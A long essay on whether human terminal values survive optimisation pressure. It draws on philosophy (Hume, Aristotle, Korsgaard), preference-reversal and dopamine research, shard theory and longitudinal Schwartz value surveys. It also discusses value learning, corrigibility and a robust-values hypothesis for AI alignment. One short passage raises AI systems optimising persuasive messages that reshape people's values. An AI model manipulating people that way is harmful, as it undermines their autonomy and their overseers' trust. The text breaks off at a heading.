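# Whether human terminal values survive heavy optimisation, and what follows for trading values away

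## What does it mean for a human value to survive optimisation?

Terminal values are the things people value for their own sake, such as their children's lives, honesty, or not killing anyone. Employers, friends, advertisers and gadgets all influence these values, and people also build institutions and machines to pursue them at scale. Whether the values survive depends partly on psychology and partly on the values themselves. The answer also matters for deciding whether to accept changes to one's values in exchange for other things, which people do.

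In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to swallow a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. Gandhi would refuse the same money for a pill that made him a killer, because he can foresee the deaths. The 1% pill is harder to refuse, because a man 99% as pacifist as Gandhi is very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives. If he takes it, and we ignore that the same offer will be made again, has his pacifism survived? He behaves as he did yesterday and says the same things about violence, but he has sold some of his reluctance to murder.

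### Values, preferences and proxies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* explains the difference between ends and means with the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin because he wants her to live. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. Penicillin has instrumental value for him, and her life has terminal value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives the example of money, which is good because it buys a house near a decent school, which is good because of the education, and so on until the chain reaches something good in itself.

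"Wanted whatever the consequences" will not quite do as a definition of a terminal value. If saving the sister somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, the brother would let her die, and nobody would conclude that he had only ever valued her life as a means. Yudkowsky's way round this is to score whole outcomes, with everything that happens in them. A utility function does that: it gives each possible outcome a number. Let "sister lives" score 1 and "sister dies" score 0, and suppose that she has a 90% chance with penicillin and a 30% chance without. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over outcomes, of each outcome's probability given the action times its utility:

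EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.3. An ideal decision-maker chooses the option with the higher expected utility. "Sister lives, Earth destroyed" is another possible outcome, with its own very low utility.

The utility function doesn't include penicillin. Penicillin's value depends on the probabilities the brother assigns to its effects, so it changes when his beliefs change. Much of what looks like people changing their values is probably just people learning something. The distinction between terminal and instrumental values also matters when deciding what a trade is worth. *Terminal vs instrumental*, a short reference entry, warns that adding up instrumental values counts the same good several times. If someone wants to open the car door and drive to the shop so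 they can eat chocolate, only the chocolate should be counted.

A preference is a ranking of options, such as tea over coffee. It depends on both values and beliefs, so a woman who orders tea because she thinks coffee ruins her sleep may switch if an article changes that belief, even though her values stay the same. In practice, it is hard to separate terminal values from preferences that depend on beliefs. Someone who wants to ban guns may think that reducing crime is a terminal value until a friend asks why crime is bad. AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* goes further and concedes that nobody knows how well the concept applies to living things.

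Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects or reshapes things, including people, to score higher on some measure. A family that picks the flat nearest the station from three listings applies very little. If it searched every room in the country by the same rule, it would apply far more, and would end up with a room above the platform that is too small to live in. Distance to the station was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the family cared about. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimises it.

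A proxy can also change the person who uses it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes two travellers in Europe who wore step counters and skipped the opera because it offered too few steps. Nguyen doesn't object to counting steps as such. A person can pursue a step target for a few months, ask whether she feels better, and put the counter away if she doesn't, so her fuller idea of health still guides her decisions. Value capture is his term for cases where the simplified measure takes over her deliberation instead, without her adapting it to her own life.

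### Three questions that look like one

"Do human values survive optimisation?" can be a question about persistence, error tolerance, or suitability as a target. A value persists if a person still holds it after optimisation pressure has acted on her. Her values tolerate error if optimising a slightly wrong copy of them still gives a result that is good by the correct ones. A value is a suitable target if she would endorse the result of maximising it when it is correctly stated. People often switch between these questions, but their answers differ.

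A woman may believe all her life that she must not murder, so that her value persists about as well as a value can. Yet a system built to minimise the number of murders would kill one person to prevent two other murders, and she would be appalled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a problem for any theory on which the right act is the one with the best outcome. Declaring murder extremely bad does not help, because two murders are then worse than one. Some philosophers let the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person, so that her own murders weigh more in her ranking than other people's do. But common sense also forbids her to murder once today to stop herself murdering twice next year, so the ranking would have to change over time as well. It is simpler to say that her value was never a quantity to be minimised.

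One person's values may even differ in how well they suit optimisation. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon grants that pleasure and pain may simply be things to promote or reduce, but denies that all other values work this way. Friendship is one of his cases. Someone who drops an old friend to make time for two new ones is not obviously respecting the value of friendship. Thomas Hurka replies in *Value and Friendship* (2006) that a promoting view can account for this. It can treat friendship as having the right attitudes to the good and bad things in a friend's life, and it can give those things more weight than the same things in a stranger's. Hurka's reply may work, but it makes the target much more complex than "more friendship".

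Error tolerance can fail even when nothing else does. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. They might well fund the same hospitals. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, observes in *An even deeper atheism* that at the extreme, classical utilitarians would seek a universe of bliss and negative utilitarians would seek nothingness. A convinced classical utilitarian might be delighted with the bliss, so his value is a suitable target by his own standards, and he has never wavered in it. But optimising a copy of that value with the happiness term missing would still empty the universe. Value fragility is the general claim that human values are like this, in that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when optimised hard.

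Heavy optimisation can also satisfy a value by its own measure and still produce a result that the person would reject, and people can lose values that may be safe to maximise. A grandmother wants her grandchildren fed. A tireless cook with slightly wrong recipes would still feed them a huge amount, so the errors would barely matter by that measure. She would soon dismiss him, and she would dismiss a cook with the right recipes too. Or take a nurse who went into the work to relieve pain and twenty years later cares mostly about her pay grade. If Scanlon's concession about pain is sound, the value she lost was among the safest to maximise.

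Conflating suitability, error tolerance and power weakens an argument. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* warns against a future under any single set of values, "regardless of what those values are", which sounds like a worry about suitability. But it supports this by claiming that value is fragile, which concerns error tolerance, and that one's own values are unlikely to win, which concerns power. Someone could refute both claims without addressing the original worry.

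Whether a value has persisted depends on what counts as still holding it. Nguyen describes an academic who would say she cares about truth and understanding, but who now judges her papers by their citations. He calls this application capture: she describes her value in the same words as before, but uses the measure when she applies it. A questionnaire about her values would therefore show no change.

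### The robust values hypothesis

The robust values hypothesis is a worked-out version of the opposite view to value fragility. Its proposer posed it as an open question and asked for evidence on either side. It concerns roughly the smallest subset of human values that carries most of the content of the "benevolent" ones, meaning those that people would be happy for an arbitrarily capable system to optimise.

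According to the hypothesis, a broad basin of attraction surrounds that subset. A basin of attraction is like a bowl in which a marble ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Here, the basin is a neighbourhood of nearby value sets that are all acceptable to optimise. The wider it is, the more robust the values are, in the sense that they tolerate more error.

The hypothesis also holds that the subset is a fairly natural abstraction, meaning a concept that most capable learning systems would arrive at because it makes the world easier to describe, as "tree" does. Naturalness is relevant to whether a machine would find the target in the first place, but it doesn't answer any of the three questions. Finding the target matters because even a wide basin is not much use if the machine starts at a random point in a vast space and will probably miss it.

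The final claim is that value sets inside the basin stay suitable as targets under optimisation, and that the more pressure they can bear, the more robust they are. Measuring robustness by degree is useful because a target might be fine for a cautious assistant but ruinous for a system able to rearrange galaxies. A target passes the weaker test of suitability if optimising it causes no existential catastrophe, which includes squandering most of the future's potential. It passes the stronger test if fully informed people would be happy with the system pursuing it.

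The definition does not require values to persist, so human values could have an enormous basin and people could still lose them. The definition is also close to circular. If the privileged values are defined as the ones that are safe to give to an arbitrarily capable optimiser, they are suitable by definition, and the open question is how much of what people care about is among them. Scanlon would presumably exclude friendship. The hypothesis also takes its notion of a value from shard theory, an account of how minds learn what to pursue. Shard theory counts anything that influences decisions in some context as a value, but many things influence decisions without anyone valuing them for their own sake.

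The proposer cared about this because of value learning, the attempt to have a machine work out what people value and act on it. Training a model on human ratings of its answers is one version. Nobody expects the learned copy to be perfect. If the basin is broad, natural and sturdy, a rough copy is good enough, and developers might even get a well-behaved system without trying very hard. Otherwise, value learning may not be viable, and developers would have to rely on systems that are safe for some other reason, such as limiting their own impact or accepting correction.

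That last option may not avoid the problem. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI which accepts correction has a broad basin of attraction of its own, because even a rough grasp of its overseer's preferences includes the overseer's wish for a better grasp. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai answers that the overseer's current values are also a distorted copy of their true ones, because people overweight the ideology of their day and avoid arguments against it. The human and the machine together therefore need a basin that pulls them towards the human's true values, which is a stronger requirement than a range of acceptable targets around those values. Dai does not claim to know whether this pull exists. One commenter on his post guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, which seems more likely than a basin of uniform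 width.

### Where the pressure comes from

Other people are the oldest source of pressure on a person's values. Dai's examples include communities that give more status to moral certainty than to doubt, and powerful people who prefer advisers who agree with them. But outside influence doesn't by itself show that a value has been damaged. As Nguyen says, most people first get their values from parents, teachers and friends, and then adjust them to fit.

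Competition for money and applicants can change what people do with or without changing what they value, so conduct alone is poor evidence of whether a value has persisted. Nguyen draws on *Engines of Anxiety*, in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after *US News and World Report* began to rank American law schools. Schools had pursued different missions, such as serving poor local communities. The ranking formula gave no credit for that, so a school that stuck to such a mission fell in the table and quickly lost donations and student interest. Most schools gave in. Nguyen points out that the administrators may have kept their values and only responded to incentives, whereas most of the students seemed to care about rank for itself.

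Wearable technology keeps a score constantly in view. Published figures can have a similar pull even when no reward is attached. When a United Nations committee began ranking countries by a Human Development Index, it warned loudly that the number was a gross simplification. Governments still became intensely interested in their rankings, according to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose study Nguyen cites.

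Reflection is a pressure on values that comes from within the person. Carlsmith describes human minds as tangles of half-compatible drives that people make more consistent over time, with results that depend on small details. If consistency is the only constraint on this process, two people who start with similar values could end up with very different ones. But reflection is also the only pressure on this list that people commonly want to change their values. For example, a man who gives up on revenge after ten years of thought has lost a value, but he may well be glad he did.

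AI systems can influence people and change the world at the same time. Dai worries about messages an AI has optimised for persuasion, exotic new experiences, and people modifying themselves before they understand the consequences. Meanwhile, the same systems may be pursuing a learned version of what those people wanted earlier.

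## Do people have terminal values at all?

Persistence, error tolerance and suitability as a target are all properties of terminal values, so the three questions about them arise only if people have terminal values. Hume and Aristotle argued that everyone must have some, because a chain of wanting one thing for the sake of another has to end somewhere. After a century of psychology, the things people want for their own sake look much less like a fixed list.

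### Why wanting has to stop somewhere

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. He might also say that he needs his health to work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure, but he can't give a reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume thinks that this series of reasons can't go on forever, so something must be desirable on its own account, and that feeling rather than reason determines what it is.

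The regress is much older than Hume. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire would be "empty and vain". He also concludes that everything aims at a single chief good, and several modern commentators accuse him of a logical slip here, because even if every chain of purposes ends in something wanted for its own sake, different chains may end in different things.

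Vranas (2005) defends Aristotle on this point in *Aristotle on the Best Good*. On Vranas's reading, Aristotle starts from two assumptions: that there is an end for whose sake people pursue everything else, and that there is an end they pursue for the sake of nothing else. Call the first end *a*. The step from these assumptions to the conclusion that *a* satisfies both is valid, because people pursue every other end for the sake of *a*, so no other end can satisfy the second.

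Vranas finds a different gap in the argument, which is more important here. A chain of reasons can avoid being infinite by going round in a circle, with *a* wanted for the sake of *b*, *b* for *c*, and *c* for *a*, so that nothing comes last. Hume's man might exercise for his health, want his health so that he can work, work for the money, and spend the money on a gym. The scholars Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe object that such a man could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for itself. Vranas answers that he might also want some of it for itself, as he would if he enjoyed the gym.

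Aristotle says we would choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues even if nothing resulted from them, and that we also choose them for the sake of happiness. So the same thing can be both an end and a means. The regress argument makes it very plausible that a person wants at least one thing for its own sake, but it leaves open how many such things there are, whether they stay the same, and whether everything else the person wants derives from them.

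### Terminal does not mean selfish, or intrinsic

Yudkowsky distinguishes terminal from instrumental values without relying on a regress. He assigns utilities to outcomes and scores an action only by the outcomes it makes likely. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses this distinction against the claim that everyone is ultimately selfish. In its example, a philosopher insists that a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. When she dies pushing him out of the way of a truck, the philosopher says instead that she must have valued that choice above the others.

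But an ideal decision-maker always picks the action with the highest expected utility, so "she valued that choice most" would be true whatever she did, and we can't learn from it which outcomes she was aiming at. She has to imagine her son alive in order to aim at that outcome, and although the imagining happens in her head, she is imagining a living boy.

In this model, instrumental values are only shortcuts in planning. Getting into the car usually leads to getting to the shop, so it is efficient to plan for getting into the car. The shortcut fails when getting into the car would not lead to the shop, and nobody would then rip the door off just to be inside.

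Yudkowsky's model shows that the idea of terminal values is coherent and doesn't collapse into selfishness. The model separates terminal from instrumental values cleanly, but that isn't evidence that people do, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim it is. He suspects that the brain stores both kinds in much the same way, without a label on either.

Philosophers have often put more into the idea of a terminal value than it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* says that intrinsic value has traditionally meant the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", as though these were the same. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) separates them. Whether a good is final or instrumental depends on whether people value it as an end or as a means, while whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on whether its goodness comes from the thing itself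 or from some other source. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) discusses the resulting claim that some things have final value without having intrinsic value.

*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) uses the everyday example of keepsakes. Suppose a widower keeps his wife's cheap watch in a drawer. He doesn't wear it or expect anything from it, so he isn't valuing it as a means. Yet he values it only because it was hers, and an identical watch would mean nothing to him. The essay also distinguishes between a thing that is itself the ultimate object of concern and one that contributes value to something larger. The widower presumably isn't keeping the watch on the watch's behalf, in the way he once looked after his wife on hers.

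A value is "terminal" if a person values the thing as an end. The value can still depend on history and circumstances. For example, a person who values a watch as an end because of who once owned it may stop valuing it if he discovers that it belonged to somebody else.

### Ends that change along the way

John Dewey objected to the idea that people first settle their ends and then look for means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he borrows Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners find that they like the taste of the meat. From then on they build houses, shut pigs in them and burn the houses down to get more. Dewey argues that this is ridiculous only if the worth of an end depends on the means needed to reach it.

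Yudkowsky's model can account for part of this, since "roast pork and no house" is a different outcome from "roast pork and a house" and can have a lower utility. But Dewey also thinks that people work out what they want by trying to get it. A couple who want four children may learn from the first how much sleep and money a child takes, and end up wanting something neither of them could have described beforehand. They may have discovered an old value or made a new one. If people have a fixed list of ends, every such case must be a discovery, and it is hard to see what would justify that claim.

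The personality psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that means turn into ends. He called this functional autonomy, meaning that a motive persists after the need that started it has gone. A man who went to sea to earn a living still longs to be back on a ship after he has made enough money to stop. A craftsman keeps doing careful work even when it no longer affects his income or earns him praise. Allport compared this to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer draws nourishment from it.

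The examples are suggestive, but they are mostly anecdotes, and each has other possible explanations. The sailor, for instance, may miss the company rather than the sea. Repetition also can't be enough to create a terminal value, because plenty of people do the same job for thirty years and would leave tomorrow if they won the lottery. Still, most readers will know a miser or a retired workaholic. If Allport is even partly right, people have more terminal values than Hume's questioning would reveal, but which ones they have depends on how they happened to spend their time.

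### Choices made up on the spot

Dewey and Allport describe ends that persist between choices. Experiments on gambling suggest that people instead form many of their preferences only when asked.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran the first ones, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One pair looked like this:

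| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they considered each bet separately and stated the lowest price they would sell it for if they owned it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should want more money for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

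Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people attend to different features when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. A price is in dollars, so people setting one start from the size of the prize and don't adjust far enough for the odds. When they choose, the odds count for more.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott found this alarming and designed experiments to discredit its application to economics. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) lists thirteen possible explanations, including that participants might have expected a trick because the earlier experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott paid one group a flat fee and let another play for real money. When participants in the flat-fee group chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time. In the group playing for real money, the figure was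 70%. The opposite reversal happened only a little over a tenth of the time in each group. Carelessness should produce both kinds about equally, so it doesn't explain the result.

The reversals are weaker evidence against terminal values than they first seem, because dollars are a means. Every one of those students would presumably have taken $5 over $4 under either method, but they had no existing rate for trading a better chance of winning against a bigger prize. Similarly, a person can be quite sure that she wants her children to be healthy and still have no settled view on how much extra risk of illness would be worth a move to a better school.

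The exchange rates are also unreliable for things closer to ends. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The answers seem to express concern about drowning birds, but they give almost no information about how much a bird is worth to people. If a terminal value has to specify how much something matters, then many people who care about birds don't have a terminal value about them.

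### Wanting, liking and context

Hume's man gives pleasure and pain as his final reasons, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. Liking, in Berridge's sense, is the pleasure of getting something. Wanting is the pull towards it, which depends heavily on the chemical messenger dopamine.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson describe the central experiment in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward?* (1998). They destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar on their tongues, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do, and they still gaped at bitter liquid. They seemed to like sugar as much as before, even though they no longer wanted it.

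Wanting can also appear before any liking. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although the salt had never tasted good to them.

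This evidence comes from rats, and Berridge distinguishes this low-level pull from a person's considered goals. But human addiction seems similar, with users who crave a drug more as they enjoy it less. There are at least three possible answers to what such a person wants for its own sake: what he craves, what he enjoys, and what he would say he was living for. Anyone making a single list of his ends has to pick one of these or explain how to combine them.

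Shard theory explains human values by how rewards shape them, instead of offering a list of terminal values. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner give the example of a baby whose brain treats the taste of sugar as a reward. When the baby happens to get juice, the reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, which were responding to particular things, such as a cup within reach or perhaps a parent's face. At first the baby just grabs at juice in front of it. As it learns more about the world, the same influence starts to shape plans, such as toddling to the kitchen. A shard is a bundle of such influences that grew out of similar rewards. A person's values are her shards, each of which steers her when she is in circumstances like those in which it formed.

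The theory helps explain why many people would ruin an expensive suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond but wouldn't send the price of the suit to save a child abroad. This would be strange if "saving children" had a fixed weight in their decisions, but it is what we would expect if it is an influence triggered by the sight and sound of a child in trouble.

Pope and Turner's account assumes that most of the cortex starts out roughly blank and that reward shapes much of what follows. People who think evolution built in more specific motives will doubt it. The account also doesn't easily explain why some people do notice the inconsistency about the two children and start sending money. Pope and Turner can say that another shard, perhaps one for being consistent, had more influence in those cases, but then the outcome depends heavily on which shards influence a person's thinking.

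### Taking the consequences away

An obvious way to test for a terminal value is to imagine the thing without any of its effects and see whether the person still wants it. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, explains that this is necessary because an instrumental value that reliably accompanies a terminal one is easy to mistake for it. Someone who believes that biodiversity matters in itself can consider a rare rodent whose disappearance would make no difference to people, ecosystems or science. If he doesn't mind losing it, he valued biodiversity for its effects.

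Suppose a woman wants a promotion because of the salary. She imagines that the extra money could never buy anything, but that her colleagues would still see the figure. She would still like the raise, so part of what she wanted was status. She then imagines getting the title and the invitations while everyone privately believes that her uncle arranged the promotion. Most of the appeal disappears, so apparently she wanted status because she took it as a sign of respect.

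If people thought highly of her but never treated her any better for it, she would still want some of their respect. But she would be embarrassed if they respected her for a colleague's work. Aristotle noticed the same thing about honour. People want it from those who know them, and for their virtue, which suggests that they want assurance that they are good. He then considered virtue without its results, and pointed out that a man could be virtuous while asleep all his life, but nobody would call him happy. So perhaps the woman wants to do good work and to be conscious while she does it.

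The exercise has taught her something, and it stopped at a sensible place, but it doesn't show how much each reason matters to her. Suppose she would work ten extra hours a week for the promotion with both the spending money and the respect. Without the money she would work seven, and without the respect as well, only one. That makes the money worth three hours and the respect worth six. But if she removes the respect first, she might still work nine hours for the money, then drop to one when the money goes. Now the respect is worth one hour and the money eight. Either reason alone would get her to work most of the hours, so the share each one gets depends on which she removes first. The one hour left at the end doesn't depend on the order, and it is the best candidate for something she values in the promotion itself, unless it is only habit.

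A forum exchange from April 2026 shows the test failing in a more basic way. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka asks what a dictator would do if he could have anything he wanted and think for as long as he liked. Habryka guesses that most of the cruelty was a way to stay in power, and that the dictator would have little use for it afterwards. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, disagreed, arguing that plenty of people enjoy having power over others for its own sake and get a distinct kick out of terrorising them.

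One reply was that the sadist values the feeling, and power is a means to it. If he started to feel awful every time he exercised power over somebody, he would probably stop. The objection to this was that the same reasoning turns every preference into a preference for the enjoyment of satisfying it. If that were true, people would be happy to wirehead (have the pleasure fed straight to their brains), but most probably wouldn't choose to.

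A commenter then suggested sorting preferences by whether people would still have them if acting on them stopped feeling good. Parents look after their children even when it is miserable, so that preference would survive, whereas people walk out of films that bore them. The commenter thought the desire to lord it over people would disappear like the desire to watch films, but would rather not bet the fate of the world on being right.

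Removing the feeling and removing the power are separate tests, however, and they can give different results. The sadist might give up domination if it made him feel awful, but also refuse a drug that gave him the same thrill without power over anyone. Similarly, film lovers leave dull films, but few would swap the cinema for a pill that gave the same enjoyment. Enjoyment may be a condition for valuing the film without being the thing valued, just as the watch's history was a condition for the widower valuing it. If the sadist wants power and the thrill together, and neither alone, there is no further fact about which of them is terminal.

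Continuing to want something without enjoying it is also weak evidence of a terminal value. A heroin user who no longer enjoys the drug but can't stop wanting it passes this test as easily as a mother feeding her baby at three in the morning, even though she stands by what she is doing and he may hate it.

All of these answers are guesses about imaginary situations. If the way a question is asked can reverse a choice between two simple bets, it can surely affect what somebody says about power without pleasure. If shard theory is right, the problem is worse, because a thought experiment about a salary that buys nothing is a new context and may activate different influences from those that keep her at her desk until nine.

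### A web with some heavy parts

The evidence counts against the idea that a short, fixed list of ends with exact weights underlies everything else a person wants. It doesn't justify saying that people have no terminal values. Hume's man can give no further reason for hating pain, and the mother really did want her son to survive.

Whether a value is terminal is better understood as a matter of degree. A value is more terminal the more of it remains when its usual consequences are removed, and the more widely this holds across situations and ways of asking. By that standard, most people's concern for their children is very terminal, wanting the promotion is slightly terminal, and going to the gym might fall anywhere on the scale. This account doesn't require a bottom layer of values that all the others rest on. In Vranas's circle, some of the ends support each other and are also wanted partly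 for their own sake, and Allport's sailor shows how this intrinsic appeal could shift from one part of the circle to another over a lifetime.

The graded view changes what it means for a value to persist. If values were items on a list, a person would either still have one or have lost it. On the graded view, Gandhi's pacifism can lose a hundredth of its strength, or keep its strength but come to depend on his reputation for it, and he would call it pacifism either way. The second change is probably harder to notice, even for someone watching him, because he behaves the same until the reputation stops being worth having.

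## How stable are people's values in ordinary life?

Twenty years of work, marriage and bad news might wear down a value as much as an offer like Gandhi's, which few people ever get. Psychologists have looked for this by repeatedly asking the same people what matters to them, in one case over 26 years. Most adults give fairly similar answers each time, and their priorities shift slowly, often in the same direction as everyone else's. How much we can infer about terminal values from this depends on what the questionnaires measure.

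### Schwartz's ten values

Most of this research uses a list of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The definitions below follow *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025).

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one sees often), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
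| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by society's standards), power (status and control over people and resources) |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism (pleasure) |

Schwartz arranged these values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides conflict, so someone who cares a lot about power usually cares less about universalism.

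The Schwartz Value Survey asks people to rate 57 terms from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Some people find that too abstract, so the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes imaginary people instead, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents say on a six-point scale how much each person is like them.

Some people rate every value highly, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her answers. Her score for security then measures how much she cares about security compared with the other values on the list. This is sensible if values guide decisions by their relative weight. But if she came to care half as much about all ten values, her scores might hardly change.

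### Three kinds of stability

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla rate tradition and excitement on a six-point scale at 25 and again at 45.

| | Tradition at 25 | Tradition at 45 | Excitement at both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their places relative to one another. For tradition it is perfect here, with a correlation of 1, because Ann cares least about it at both ages and Carla cares most. Mean-level change is change in the group's average, which for tradition rose from 2 to 5. Within-person change is change in one person's own ratings, or in how she ranks her values. All three people preferred excitement at 25 and tradition at 45.

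The average can also stay the same when individuals change a lot. If Ann had gone from 1 to 3 and Carla from 3 to 1, while Ben stayed at 2, the average would still have been 2. Persistence concerns what happens within a person, so neither a high correlation nor a steady average is enough to establish it.

### Following the same people for years

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the portrait questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties and repeated it four and eight years later. The rank-order correlations for the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. For three-quarters of people, the correlation between their own earlier and later orderings of the values was above 0.45 in the first interval and above 0.61 in the second. The other quarter reordered their values quite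 a bit. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important, and achievement became less so.

Teenagers' values are less stable. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, the rank-order correlations over three years ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, although that study divided the values more finely. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable, except that women's conservation values were most stable at 50 and less so afterwards.

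*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) uses data from a Dutch panel of 1,599 people who answered seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The rank-order correlation over the twelve years averaged only 0.44, which looks like a lot of change.

But the correlation was only about 0.53 between one survey and the next, and it was almost the same for three-year gaps as for one-year gaps. If lasting change had brought the correlation down to 0.53 in a single interval and had continued at that pace for all six, the twelve-year correlation would have been about 0.53⁶, or 0.02. Noise in the questionnaire is a much more likely explanation. For example, Leijen and colleagues had to measure stimulation and power with one question each. If noise alone would hold the correlation to about 0.55 even when nobody changed, the twelve-year correlation between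 people's underlying values would be roughly 0.44 ÷ 0.55 = 0.8.

This correction is crude because it assumes that errors in different years are unrelated, and it may treat real changes as noise, such as people caring more about security in a bad month than in a good one. Still, the Dutch figures look mostly like values fluctuating around a fixed point, which is very different from drifting away from it.

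Some people's values, or at least their answers, changed a great deal. The correlation between a person's ordering of values in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.61, but it was below 0.47 for a quarter of people. One person's ordering was almost exactly reversed, though that person may have misread the scale. The average was 0.48 for the youngest group, born from 1980 onwards, and 0.64 for baby boomers. These figures cover only the people who stayed in the panel for twelve years, about a quarter of the original respondents, and people with settled lives may be more likely to keep filling in surveys.

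The longest studies come from Germany. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed 242 highly educated peace activists over 18 years and a representative sample of 7,833 people, some of whom were followed for 26 years. In both groups, self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, while self-enhancement became less important. The activists' average rating for conservation rose noticeably but not drastically, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, between their late twenties and mid-forties.

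Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood, noting that about 45% of the variation in the activists' scores was within people rather than between them. But steady individual trends explained only about 5% of the variation. Most of the rest was movement up and down, which again includes noise. Their conclusion seems right about the direction of change, but values probably change less than the 45% figure suggests.

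### War, migration and children

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) comb
ined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, or at two points in time. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A dash means the paper reports no significant pooled result.

| Event | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness |
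|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time passing, no particular event | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Education | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | 0.22 | – | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Economic change in the region | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| War or terrorism | 0.94 | – | – | – |

Moving to another country appears to change people's values less than the passing of time does, and the same is mostly true of going to university. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing a change in someone's values to the event that came before it. War and economic upheaval are the only events that may have a large effect, and the evidence comes from three samples for war and two for economic upheaval.

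The direction of these effects is also unclear. Conservation and openness are opposites on Schwartz's circle, so they shouldn't both rise, yet every figure is positive. Pop and David were looking for how much values changed rather than in which direction, and if the pooled figures ignore direction, noise alone would push them above zero. Results also varied so much between studies that Pop and David don't trust their overall average.

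They also looked for studies of new parents, but report no pooled effect for parenthood. There are hints in surveys of Germans. In the 1990s, having children and a happy marriage mattered most to people at around 30 and less to people at around 60. In 2004 and 2008, the importance of these things also peaked at around 30 but then held steady. Many people start families at about that age, but we can't tell from the timing whether having children changes what people value or whether people have children once they come to value it.

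### Do people foresee their own change?

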